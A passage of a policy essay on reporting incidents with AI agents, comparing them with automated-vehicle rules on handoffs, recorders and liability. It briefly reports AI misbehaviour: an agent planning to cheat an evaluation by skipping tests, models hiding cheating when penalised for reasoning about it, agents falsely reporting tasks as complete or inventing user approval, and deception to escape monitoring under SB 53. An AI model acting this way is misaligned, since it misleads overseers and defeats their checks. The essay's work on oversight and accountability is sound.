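**The general-purpose rules** already apply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The deadlines in the table come from the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. According to act legal, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file before they know the cause.

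The code also contains a mild version of the duty to look that Consumer Reports wants for cars. It asks companies to consider reviewing media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and businesses that build on their models to report problems. Reviewing those sources would not have informed Ford any sooner about the San Antonio incident, which it took nearly two weeks to learn about by monitoring a forum. A direct channel from customers is more promising, because somebody at the retailer knows about the deletion within hours.

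Lawyers disagree about how far the European duty extends. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the EU AI Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The regulator also makes its own inquiries. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

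European reports may also go to different offices. Under the July amendment, the EU's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office will receive serious incident reports. A start-up that builds a high-risk agent on somebody else's model would generally report to a national authority, while the model's developer reports to the AI Office. Unless the two regulators share a way to match reports, each could have only part of the information about an incident, or they could count it twice, as NHTSA sometimes does.

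**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries caused by the theft of a model or by loss of control over one, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises that risk.

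A person's part in the final step can matter a great deal under these definitions. One kind of catastrophic risk is a model carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If an employee clicked "approve" before the attack began, the statute leaves room for the developer to argue that there was human oversight, although a click is poor evidence that the oversight was meaningful. The developer could also argue that it had not lost control of a model that was following a user's instruction. The definition also covers expert-level help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, even though a person would normally carry out the attack.

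**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Because the law draws heavily on California's approach, the doubt about human approval is likely to arise there too, and developers will have three days to resolve it instead of fifteen. **Illinois's SB 315**, a similar law that also focuses on large frontier developers, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could reveal incidents that a developer failed to report, but an auditor who examines only the developer will not see harm that customers never told the developer about.

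None of these laws would clearly require an AI incident report for the deleted customer records. The European rules deal with human involvement sensibly but cover a limited set of systems and harms. The American rules require reports only after a disaster, and not from ordinary businesses that use agents.

### One party, every party, or the first to file

Researchers have proposed ways to let more people report. Wei and Heim separate who files a report from whether filing is compulsory, so a rule can require some parties to report and invite others to do so. Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. SB 53 partly does this by letting members of the public, as well as developers, report to the state. This helps when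 only the customer whose account has vanished notices the failure, but voluntary reports cannot replace a requirement that the companies holding the evidence report.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 items for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, but does not oblige anyone to file a report. A shared format would help regulators recognize when reports from a retailer and a model developer concern the same event.

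An invented example shows how the choice of duty-holder affects the number of reports. Suppose there are 1,000 reportable incidents, and within a month the model developer learns of 10% of them, the agent builder 20%, the deploying organisation 90% and the tool provider 30%. Individual users have no duty, just as drivers have none under NHTSA's order. If each party learns independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them knows about an incident is:

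1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 95%

| Design | Incidents reported | Reports filed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model developer must report | 100 | 100 |
| Only the agent builder must report | 200 | 200 |
| Only the deploying organisation must report | 900 | 900 |
| All four must report | 950 | 1,500 |
| All four must report until one files, and they check | 950 | 950 |
| The same, but each informed party has an even chance of assuming that another has filed | 600 | 600 |

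In the last row, each party is half as likely to act, so the chance of a report falls to 1 − (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.55 × 0.85), or about 60%. About 350 incidents that at least one company knew about then go unreported, even though nobody intended to hide them. But the parties' knowledge is linked, because a supplier usually hears of a problem from its customer, so adding more duty-holders would help less than the table suggests.

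**A duty on one party** is the simplest to enforce. A regulator can name the leading model developers in a short list, as NHTSA does with carmakers. But developers are poorly placed to notice ordinary harm, so putting the duty on them would repeat Ford's problem throughout the industry. Putting it on the deploying organisation finds far more incidents in the example, but any business with a subscription can be a deployer. Many would not know about the rule, and those that did would know the least about what the agent did. They would often report that an employee had deleted some records when the agent had done it.

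**Requiring every party to report** produces several independent accounts, which are valuable when control has changed hands. The retailer's report would contain the employee's command, and the agent builder's would contain the origin of the script. This requirement also produces the duplicates that NHTSA found unhelpful. Each company would have to investigate separately, and a regulator could spend much of its time matching 1,500 reports to 950 events.

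**A duty on every party until one files** keeps most of the coverage at a lower cost, if it fixes two faults in NHTSA's version. A company should be able to rely on another's report only if it has the report's number. The first report should also name every other party the filer knows was involved, and the regulator should send each of them a copy. Each would then have perhaps ten days to correct the report, add to it or state that it has nothing to add.

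Naming the others gives them notice. Under NHTSA's order, a company that learns of a crash only from another company's report has no duty to report unless it has different information. With agents, the builder may first hear of an incident from another company's report, which should prompt it to check its logs. A statement of "nothing to add" is also somewhat useful because the regulator can hold the company to it if evidence emerges later.

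This design also has drawbacks. The first company to file gets to frame the event, and a retailer keen to blame its supplier could name half a dozen companies with little connection to the event. Copies of the report may contain trade secrets or customers' personal data, which the regulator would have to remove. The filer may not know whose model is inside the agent it bought, so the form must accept "unknown" along with any account or product name that could help trace the model. It would be fairer to require small businesses only to notify their supplier promptly, as the EU does for deployers, and leave the full report to the agent builder.

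The deadline should depend on what a company can reasonably know. If the retailer discovers the deletion on Monday and learns on Friday that an agent wrote the script, a deadline running from Monday could expire before the retailer knows that the incident is reportable. A deadline running from a confirmed cause would reward a slow investigation. NHTSA's approach suggests a workable compromise, which is to start the deadline when anyone credibly alleges that an agent contributed to the harm. Article 73 is similar in that a provider must report as soon as it finds a reasonably likely link between its AI system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.

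A deadline that starts at notice doesn't work against a company that avoids receiving notice. Requiring every report to give both the date of the harm and the date of notice would at least make the delay measurable. A regulator could then compare suppliers by their typical delay, and an agent builder that learns of its agents' failures a month after the harm would have to explain why its customers cannot reach it sooner.

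## Recording who had control: vehicle recorders and agent logs

A company can learn of a crash promptly and still not know who was driving. Ford's automatic crash messages didn't include whether BlueCruise was on, and NHTSA set aside some Autopilot crashes for lack of data. Reconstructing a handoff requires two kinds of record. A *control record* lists who or what had control and when each handoff was requested, accepted or refused. A *sensor log* stores data on what the vehicle detected and how it moved, such as camera images, speed and the distance to the car ahead.

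In the Tempe crash, a control record would have shown little more than the final alert and the operator's hand on the wheel. Investigators needed the car's other data to learn how early it had detected the pedestrian. But a sensor log that shows a car braked may not show whether the software or a person applied the brakes.

### What an automated car must record

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways and similar roads while a person stays ready to take over. Every car with such a system must carry a recorder that makes an entry when:

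- the driver switches the system on;
- the system switches off, with the reason (a button, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake);
- the system asks the driver to take over, with one of eight reasons, which include a system failure and an unbuckled seat belt;
- the system weakens or ignores something the driver does;
- the system starts a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a stop, usually because nobody has taken over;
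- the car detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry gives the date, the time to the second and the reason. An investigator must also be able to identify which software version was running. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary by the British transport research company TRL, compares this type of recorder to an aircraft's black box.

Because the regulation specifies what a takeover request involves, an investigator can infer from the time of a single logged request roughly what warning the driver received and how long they had to respond. The car must warn the driver with a light and with a sound or vibration, and must strengthen the warning within four seconds. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds before starting to stop by itself.

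Under the regulation, if the driver responds to a takeover request by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. The recorder's list of reasons for switching off doesn't include this kind of takeover, so it may be harder to identify afterwards than a sudden grab at the wheel.

One-second timestamps are too coarse for last-moment handoffs. If the recorder logs the system switching off at 12:00:03 and the collision at 12:00:04, the true gap could be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds, even before allowing for the clock's permitted error of one second either way. The recorder must at least preserve the order of events that share a timestamp, so that the record can show that control changed before the impact.

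Investigators can download the last 30 seconds of entries together with the data from the car's separate crash recorder. If nothing changed in those 30 seconds, they can still retrieve the last time the system went on or off during that trip. Without this, 30 seconds with no entries would not show whether the system or the driver had been driving. An agent's control record also needs to keep the last handoff, which may have happened days before the harm.

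California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which sets the rules for automated cars in public use, requires manufacturers to certify that each car stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format. Manufacturers must keep the data for three years after the collision. The DMV can also ask for the steering and braking commands the system issued, and for footage showing which objects it was tracking.

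This requirement has a gap at handoffs because it applies to collisions "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode". If the system gives up control 0.8 seconds before impact, the car is no longer in that mode, and a literal reading would not require the company to save any data. The company would still have to report the crash, since California uses the federal order's 30-second window, and the department could then ask for data that the company had no duty to keep. A recorder that runs continuously would probably have saved the data anyway, but the rule would be safer if it covered any car that was in autonomous mode at any point in the 30 seconds before the collision.

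Newer UN rules combine the two kinds of record. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to a United Nations notice (2026), one version will count as adopted six months after 30 July unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027.

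Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the new recorder should log handoffs with timestamps and record sensor data continuously around events such as collisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the drafting group also agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after.

Seven seconds of images may miss the start of a handoff. A paper that the working group discussed in May describes a collision in which the driver received a five-second alert, then an eight-second one, then a third telling them to put their hands on the wheel. Images from the last seven seconds could not have shown how the driver responded to the first alert. The control record has to cover that earlier period, which takes only a few entries.

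Parts suppliers object mainly to the cost. CLEPA, their European association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data would inflate cloud costs and complicate vehicle design. These concerns apply far more to video than to lists of handoffs. A note in Regulation 157 equates 2,500 time-stamps with about six months of use, or roughly 14 a day.

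### What the main framework for agents asks for

A car can detect a collision and save data from the seconds before it. An agent usually has no equivalent sensor, and people may discover the harm weeks later, so the record has to be made before anyone knows it will be needed.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell and colleagues, August 2025) has the most detailed proposal for which records to keep. It sorts the causes of an incident into the cognitive errors, contextual factors and system factors introduced earlier with the database case. System factors also include the developer's standing instructions to the model, and contextual factors include the information available to the model.

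To determine which of these causes applied, investigators need three kinds of information. *Activity logs* contain the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including prompts, web pages, reasoning text and actions. *System documentation* identifies the exact version of the model and the surrounding software, and includes a change log. *Tool information* covers what each tool could do, how the agent gained access to it, and its state before, during and after use.

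Under the framework, a company should report the software version, a description of the tools, and activity logs with sensitive parts removed. It should keep the complete logs and release them if an investigation needs them. This division suits handoffs because a short report can identify a change of control, and investigators can use the full logs to find out what led to it.

In the database case, the activity log would reveal the faulty matching rule within minutes, and it would contain the agent's final message and the time its session ended. It would not show whether the employee read that message, or that they ran the script an hour later, because the agent took no part in either event. The framework has no field for recording who held authority at a given moment, or whether someone requested, accepted or refused a handoff.

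Ezell and colleagues discuss a closely related problem with browsers. They note that an agent's log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session. They also cite a 2024 incident in which Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent made changes that left the computer unusable. Even a complete activity log listing every command would not show that nobody was watching.

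### The fields of a control record

An agent's control record can largely follow the design of the lane-keeping recorder. The main difference is that a car's warnings have a standard form, whereas an agent writes its own handoff messages, so a time-stamped "user notified" entry is not enough to show what the user was told.

| Field | What an agent's entry should contain | What Regulation 157 stores |
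|---|---|---|
| Time and order | A time-stamp and a sequence number | Time to the second, and the order of simultaneous entries |
| Who held authority | The person, agent or company before and after the change, what each could do, and when a person last responded | The system going on or off |
| Who requested the change | The requesting party and its reason | A reason for each takeover request |
| What the receiving party was shown | The exact message or screen, including any warnings | Nothing, because the warning has a set form |
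| How long they had | The time from the request until the action would go ahead | Can be worked out from the entries |
| What they accepted | One action, a whole task or full control; also any refusal or lack of response | The system switching off, or stopping the car |
| Actions still running | Open processes, scheduled jobs and unfinished changes | The start and end of certain manoeuvres |
| Software version | The model, the agent software and the tools | The version of the lane-keeping software |

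The authority field needs more than two possible values. The California DMV's January 2026 draft of *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a car as in autonomous mode when the automated system is driving and in conventional mode when a person in the driver's seat is driving. A car steered by a remote driver fits neither description. Agents have more of these cases. For example, an employee may be allowed only to approve a payment, and a supplier's agent only to change its amount.

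A lack of response also needs its own entry. If an agent asks a question at 18:00 and goes ahead at 18:10 because nobody answered, the record should not describe that as approval. The lane-keeping recorder handles this well, because it logs the minimum-risk manoeuvre that follows when a driver ignores a request.

The software that runs the agent should fill in the record, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Shapira and colleagues, for example, recorded agents reporting tasks as complete when they were not. The list of running processes should come from the operating system, and the record of an approval should come from the screen where the person clicked to approve.

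Recording every action would defeat the purpose of a short control record. At the rate of 69 tool calls an hour calculated earlier for Copilot's agent, 2,500 entries would cover about 36 hours of running time. Activity logs can hold the individual actions, and a shared task number can link them to the control record.

### An invented log that changes the conclusion

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new system, using the account of an employee named Maria. She sees an error and takes over. Thirty-five seconds later, 3,100 orders disappear.

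| Time | Ordinary account log | Control record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | Maria's account starts job 7 | The agent has control and starts job 7, which copies orders and then deletes the originals |
| 10:14:05 | No entry | Maria presses "take over"; her screen reads "Agent stopped. You have control"; job 7 is still running |
| 10:14:40 | Maria's account deletes 3,100 orders | Job 7 deletes 3,100 orders; Maria has control |

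An investigator with only the account log would probably conclude that Maria deleted the orders. Knowing when she took over would make this seem more certain, because she had control when the harm occurred. The control record shows that the agent started the deletion and that the screen wrongly showed it as stopped. Maria had 35 seconds to cancel the job but no reason to think it was running.

The same kind of record could instead show that the agent did not cause the deletion. If the list of running jobs had been empty at 10:14:05 and Maria had then typed a command to delete the orders, the agent's work would have ended before the deletion began. The "actions still running" field distinguishes the two cases, and it is the field an ordinary log is most likely to lack.

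### Records in the hands of an interested party

The company that runs the agent usually holds the evidence and may also be at fault. Regulation 157 addresses the same conflict of interest in cars by requiring that the recorder be protected against tampering, that investigators be able to read it through the car's standard diagnostic port, and that the automated system not switch on unless the recorder is working. UN guidance on the new rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that drivers should be able to see on the car's own display when the system went on and off.

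Agent software could copy the last two ideas by making no changes while its recorder is down and by showing users the control record for their own tasks. A company could also send an outside body a *hash* of each entry as it is made. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Any later change to the text produces a different code, so the outside body could detect editing without learning anything about the contents.

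A hash can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or reveal that the software failed to make an entry. Separate records kept by each company are a better check on a handoff between them. If the sender recorded that a supplier accepted a task but the supplier recorded no acceptance, the investigator knows to examine that handoff.

### Missing names and personal data

Maria's case also depends on identifying who issued each command. The agent acted through her account, so the database could not distinguish its commands from hers. Ezell and colleagues ask companies to record how an agent obtained access, whether through the user's credentials, the developer's credentials or an account it created. Such a record helps an investigator who already knows which agent to ask about, but not an outsider who can see only an account and its traffic.

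A control record therefore needs separate identifiers for the agent, the session, the person the agent was acting for and the company operating it. An agent that starts helper agents should give each its own identifier, linked to the original agent's, or one helper's mistake will appear under the whole group's name.

More identification means more personal data, which vehicle regulators limit partly by keeping some details out of the record. UN Regulation 160, the rule for ordinary crash recorders, excludes the vehicle's identity and location, information about the driver, and the date and time, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Regulation 157 lets countries replace the clock time with the number of seconds before the crash, which preserves the order of events without revealing when someone was travelling.

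Relative times work for one car and one crash, but less well for agents, because investigators may have to match records from several companies with no shared event to count from. Code names are a better solution, with the employer keeping the list that connects them to real people. A report could then identify the approver of a command only as "user 14", and only an investigator with a good reason would learn who that was.

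Ezell and colleagues warn that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping some logs or sharing them with outside investigators. Trade secrets cause a similar problem. A control record avoids much of this problem because it contains no training data, model internals or private instructions. The main exception is the message shown to the user, which may quote a customer's file or a confidential plan. A company could store that text separately and put only its hash in the record, provided it keeps both for the same length of time.

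### Why reasoning text is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal what they plan to do. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. But they also cite work showing that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Another experiment they cite found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

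In handoffs, it is particularly risky to rely on an agent's statement that "the user has approved this", because the agent may have misread an earlier message or invented the approval. An investigator should treat the statement as a lead and look for a matching entry in the control record, where the approval comes from the user's click. A missing entry suggests that the agent acted on an approval nobody gave.

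### Legal duties and technical standards

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but specifies little about what they must contain. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The July 2026 amendment postponed all three articles, which will apply to most high-risk systems from December 2027.

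Six months is long enough to cover the payroll intrusion described earlier. Anthropic's 30-day default would be too short, although Ezell and colleagues note that the company kept data for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. But the phrase "under their control" means that the retailer would keep its database log and the agent builder its session log, with nobody responsible for connecting them.

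Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. The record of who verified the results resembles an acceptance field. Extending that requirement to other high-risk systems would be a modest change, but it would still not cover most coding agents.

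The separate code of practice for general-purpose models has a different weakness. A 2025 draft quoted by Ezell and colleagues asked companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that kept few records could satisfy that wording with a very short account.

Technical standards cover parts of a control record, but not all of it. Since 2020, OAuth, a widely used family of standards for granting software access to accounts, has included a way to state that one party is acting on behalf of another. If systems used this consistently, a database could record "agent 7, acting for Maria" instead of just "Maria". The task numbers and states in Google's Agent2Agent protocol help two companies match their records. The international bodies ISO and IEC were also drafting a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025. Account names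 and task states don't show what a person saw before approving an action, so a reporting rule would have to specify a field for that.

The rule would also have to set its own retention period. California's three years run from the collision, but an agent's records could disappear before anyone discovers the harm. The period for a control record should start no earlier than the end of the task and restart if somebody reports an incident. Keeping a record this small for three years would cost little. Full activity logs are larger and more intrusive, so companies could delete them sooner. The exception would be logs of agents that handle money or other high-stakes tasks, which Ezell and colleagues suggest storing for longer even before an incident occurs.

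## Assigning responsibility between an agent and a person

A good control record would show that Maria had control when the shop lost 3,100 orders, and that a job the agent had started deleted them. An investigator would still have to decide how responsible Maria and the agent each were. Most of the detailed thinking on this comes from liability law. Liability is a separate question from attribution, but lawyers have had to specify exactly when responsibility passes from a machine to a person, and people writing reporting rules can use some of their answers.

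### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs blame in place of a machine, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her definition, as AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone* summarises it, the human operator of a complex automated system bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions. Her examples came from aviation. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), she found that blame for failures fell on pilots even as automation increased, while the automated systems received little or no scrutiny.

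The term applies only when a person has little real control but takes most of the blame. It doesn't apply to a driver who switches the automation off and then speeds, because that driver has plenty of control and is correctly blamed.

The operator in the Tempe crash is a disputed example. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to a felony. Around the same time, a Tesla owner in California pleaded no contest to a similar charge over deaths while Autopilot was on. Prosecutors in both cases treated the driver as ultimately responsible for the car, whatever the automation was doing. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, the vehicle-safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, object in Jurist's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* that this ignored *automation complacency*, the tendency to pay less attention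 to a system that usually works. They allow that complacency may have helped both drivers avoid jail.

The Tempe operator also disputed part of the official account. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Koopman recalls her saying that she was distracted by a phone the company required her to use, and that she was not using it for entertainment.

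Others have divided the responsibility in different ways. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for safety-critical AI systems, concludes that the operator was blameworthy for failing to monitor the road and for intervening late. It also traces how Uber's failings, such as its weak risk assessment, contributed to the car's late warning, which made her job harder. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, is less critical of the operator, calling her a "liability sponge" for failures of the automation's design. The first account is more useful for preventing another crash because it records both her inattention and the reasons Uber should have expected it.

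Like the prosecutors, carmakers generally argue that drivers using driver-assistance systems are fully responsible because these systems need constant human oversight. Robertson (2024) describes this argument in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* and thinks it is probably wrong, both as a description of American law and as a view of what the law should be. Carmakers have marketed their automation in ways that encourage trust, and existing product liability law offers a way to share responsibility when that trust is misplaced.

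### Four rules for harm after a takeover

The *last-controller rule* assigns responsibility solely by who had control when the harm occurred. A *grace period* keeps the system responsible for a fixed time after it hands over control. *Shared attribution* assigns responsibility to everyone who contributed. Under a *rebuttable presumption*, the system is held responsible unless its maker produces evidence that something else was to blame.

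The table applies the rules to four invented cases from earlier sections.

| Rule | System gives up control 0.8 seconds before hitting a lorry | Driver runs a red light 28 seconds after taking over | Agent's job deletes orders 35 seconds after Maria takes over | Employee runs the agent's faulty script an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last controller | Driver | Driver | Maria | Employee |
| Ten-second grace period | System | Driver | Maria | Employee |
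| Shared attribution | System, and the driver if inattentive | Driver | Agent | Agent, and the employee if careless |
| Presumption against the system | System | System, until its maker shows that the driver was driving unaided | Agent | Agent, unless its maker shows that the employee ignored a clear warning |

The grace period gives sensible answers for the two car crashes. It fails for the two software incidents because the harm comes too late, and a 30-second look-back window fails for the same reason.

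Shared attribution fits all four cases, but somebody has to decide who contributed and, in court, by how much. The legal consequences also depend on the negligence rule. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) distinguishes *contributory negligence*, which can eliminate an injured person's compensation, from *comparative negligence*, which reduces it. Suppose a supervising driver suffers injuries worth $200,000 and a court finds the driver 25% at fault. The driver would receive $150,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under the strict form of contributory negligence. Under that strict form, a small human mistake can leave the manufacturer with nothing to pay, which is close to the result of a last-controller rule.

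An incident report can assign responsibility without using percentages. The NTSB's findings on the Tempe crash list a probable cause and several contributing factors, and Uber could act on the ones that applied to it without knowing whether it was 30% or 60% responsible.

Another approach is to choose one responsible party in advance. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, propose this kind of "one-stop shop" for automated driving in Europe. It suits compensation, since an injured pedestrian can claim from one company and leave any disputes to the companies involved. It is less useful for attribution, because the same party would be named whatever had gone wrong.

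A rebuttable presumption addresses what to conclude when evidence is missing, which sharing responsibility leaves open. The maker usually holds the logs, so it should be held responsible if it cannot produce them. This is fair only if the maker could have had the evidence. The company that built the database agent cannot see what the employee did after the session ended, so a presumption it cannot rebut would make it responsible for its customers' carelessness.

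### Widen and Koopman's "computer driver"

Widen and Koopman have developed the most detailed rules for the moment when control changes hands. They start from a legal fiction called the *computer driver*. Koopman defined it in his 2023 testimony to Congress (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*) as a computer that exerts sustained control over a vehicle's steering. This definition covers Level 2 systems as well as driverless cars.

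*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) proposes that a computer driver owe other road users a *duty of care*, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure them. A court would compare its behaviour with that of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances. If the computer driver was less careful, the manufacturer would be responsible for its negligence.

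Widen and Koopman's rule would change what an injured person has to prove. Under product liability law, someone hit by an automated car that ran a red light may need experts to find a defect in the car's design or software. Under their rule, the person would only need to show that the car ran the light, as with a human driver. Koopman wanted product liability to remain available, but as a last resort.

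The same comparison would help with agents. In the database case, an investigator could ask whether a competent human contractor would have treated everyone at one address as the same customer. The answer is plainly no, and the investigator can reach it without access to the model's internals. The comparison is harder to make when an agent does something that no person would attempt, such as editing 10,000 files in a minute.

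Widen and Koopman (2023) replace the six automation levels with four operating modes in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*. The descriptions below draw on their explanation in the podcast.

| Mode | What it covers | Who has the duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Trial vehicles with qualified test drivers | The manufacturer |
| Conventional | A human steers, perhaps with momentary help such as a nudge back into the lane | The human driver |
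| Supervisory | The car steers for a sustained period and relies on a human to help | The computer driver or the human, depending on the transition rules |
| Autonomous | The car needs no human attention | The manufacturer |

Under these rules, the company would be held responsible first for a crash like the one in Tempe, because the car was in testing mode. Koopman reasons that test software can be expected to have defects that a test driver may be unable to counteract.

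Supervisory mode combines Level 2, in which the driver must watch the road, with Level 3, in which the driver may be allowed to watch a film until the car signals for help. Koopman considers the boundary arbitrary for legal purposes because both designs depend on an available person. He would make the car responsible for keeping that person as attentive as its design requires. If the design relies on the driver to notice a stopped fire engine with three seconds' warning, the car must check that the driver is looking at the road.

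Within supervisory mode, responsibility moves as follows:

1. While the computer driver is steering, it has the duty of care.
2. It can return the duty to the human by asking the human to take over. The duty also returns if the human ignores warnings from the system that monitors the driver.
3. In both cases, the human has a ten-second "safe harbor" to regain control before the duty transfers.
4. A person must intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know that they should.

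Koopman gave the ten-second figure to AutoVision News. The last rule comes from his summary of the project, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023), where he pairs it with a need for effective driver monitoring. In the 2024 paper, the safe harbour is a part of the takeover during which the human "cannot have contributory negligence or comparative fault as a matter of law".

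In the lorry case, the driver is less than a second into the safe harbour at impact, so the computer driver still has the duty of care. If the system had asked for help 12 seconds before impact and the driver had ignored it, the duty would have passed to the driver for the last two seconds.

That second result shows the weakness of a fixed period. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers 291 metres in ten seconds, and by the end the driver may have no way to avoid the crash. Widen and Koopman themselves ask whether a car might leave its driver in an "unrecoverable position" when it requests a takeover. The ten-second figure comes from UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane-keeping, and no American state had adopted it when they wrote in 2023. It may be too short for difficult situations, because *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* says drivers need tens of seconds to respond to problems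 that require thought.

Koopman is firmer that the grace period cannot be zero. In the podcast he gives the example of a car that hands control back to the driver a tenth of a second before going over a cliff. Like the look-back window, a grace period makes the motive for a last-second handoff irrelevant.

The period for collecting data and the period for excusing a human driver after a handover have different purposes and need not match. In his testimony, Koopman asked for manufacturers to collect data on serious events if the computer driver had been active in the previous 30 seconds, whereas his safe harbour for the human driver lasts 10 seconds. Collecting data does little harm if the human driver turns out to be at fault, but excusing that driver for 30 seconds would be hard to defend.

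### How the UK treats a driver after a request to take over

Parliament wrote a version of these rules into the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which creates the role of *user-in-charge*, a person in an automated vehicle who is in a position to control it while an authorised self-driving feature does the driving. The sections on this role did not come into force when the Act passed.

The user-in-charge of a self-driving vehicle commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. A separate organisation, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for the driving and faces civil sanctions, according to the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024). The immunity covers only criminal offences arising from the driving itself, so a drunk user-in-charge is still subject to laws about the driver's condition.

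When the car needs a person to drive, it issues a *transition demand*, which starts a *transition period*. Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* says the government must impose requirements designed to ensure that this period is long enough for the person to prepare and then take control, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds. The requirements must also be designed to ensure that anyone who might legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand. The car must keep driving safely during the period, give a further alert when it ends, and deal safely with a person who never responds.

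The driver's position then depends on the stage:

- **During the transition period**, the immunity continues.
- **After the period ends**, the immunity stops, even if the person has not touched the controls. It continues, however, for an offence that results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unresponsive person.
- **After the person takes over**, they answer for their own driving. They still have immunity for an offence that results from something the vehicle did earlier, unless their own driving since then has also contributed by falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

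Suppose a self-driving feature steers towards the wrong side of a motorway slip road, and the driver takes over one second before the car crosses the line. The immunity applies if the driver brakes hard but cannot stop in time, but probably not if the driver accelerates to beat an oncoming car.

That last provision is the best legal model for agents because it has no time limit. An investigator of the database incident could ask whether the harm resulted from something the agent did while working, and then whether the employee's later conduct also fell below the standard of a careful, competent person in that job. An office worker who ran a script after the agent reported that it was ready has probably met that standard, but a database administrator who skipped the usual backup has not. Running the script six weeks later would not change these answers.

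A less prominent provision of the Act is useful for another problem from the previous section, that an agent's commands can appear under a person's name. The Act makes the user-in-charge the legal driver for other purposes, but adds that this does not mean they caused behaviour that was in fact the vehicle's. A reporting rule could similarly provide that a command an agent issues from Maria's account is not Maria's act.

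The Act requires a person who claims the immunity in a criminal case to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not expired. The car's records are likely to be the best evidence of both, and without them a driver could lose the immunity through no fault of their own.

The Act also excludes the cars involved in most of the crashes described so far. A feature counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor the vehicle or the road in case they need to intervene. Autopilot and BlueCruise, as Level 2 systems, would not qualify, so their drivers would remain responsible throughout. Widen and Koopman designed their supervisory mode for these drivers. Most people who use AI agents are in a similar position, since they are expected to check the agent's work.

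### When a person's approval should count

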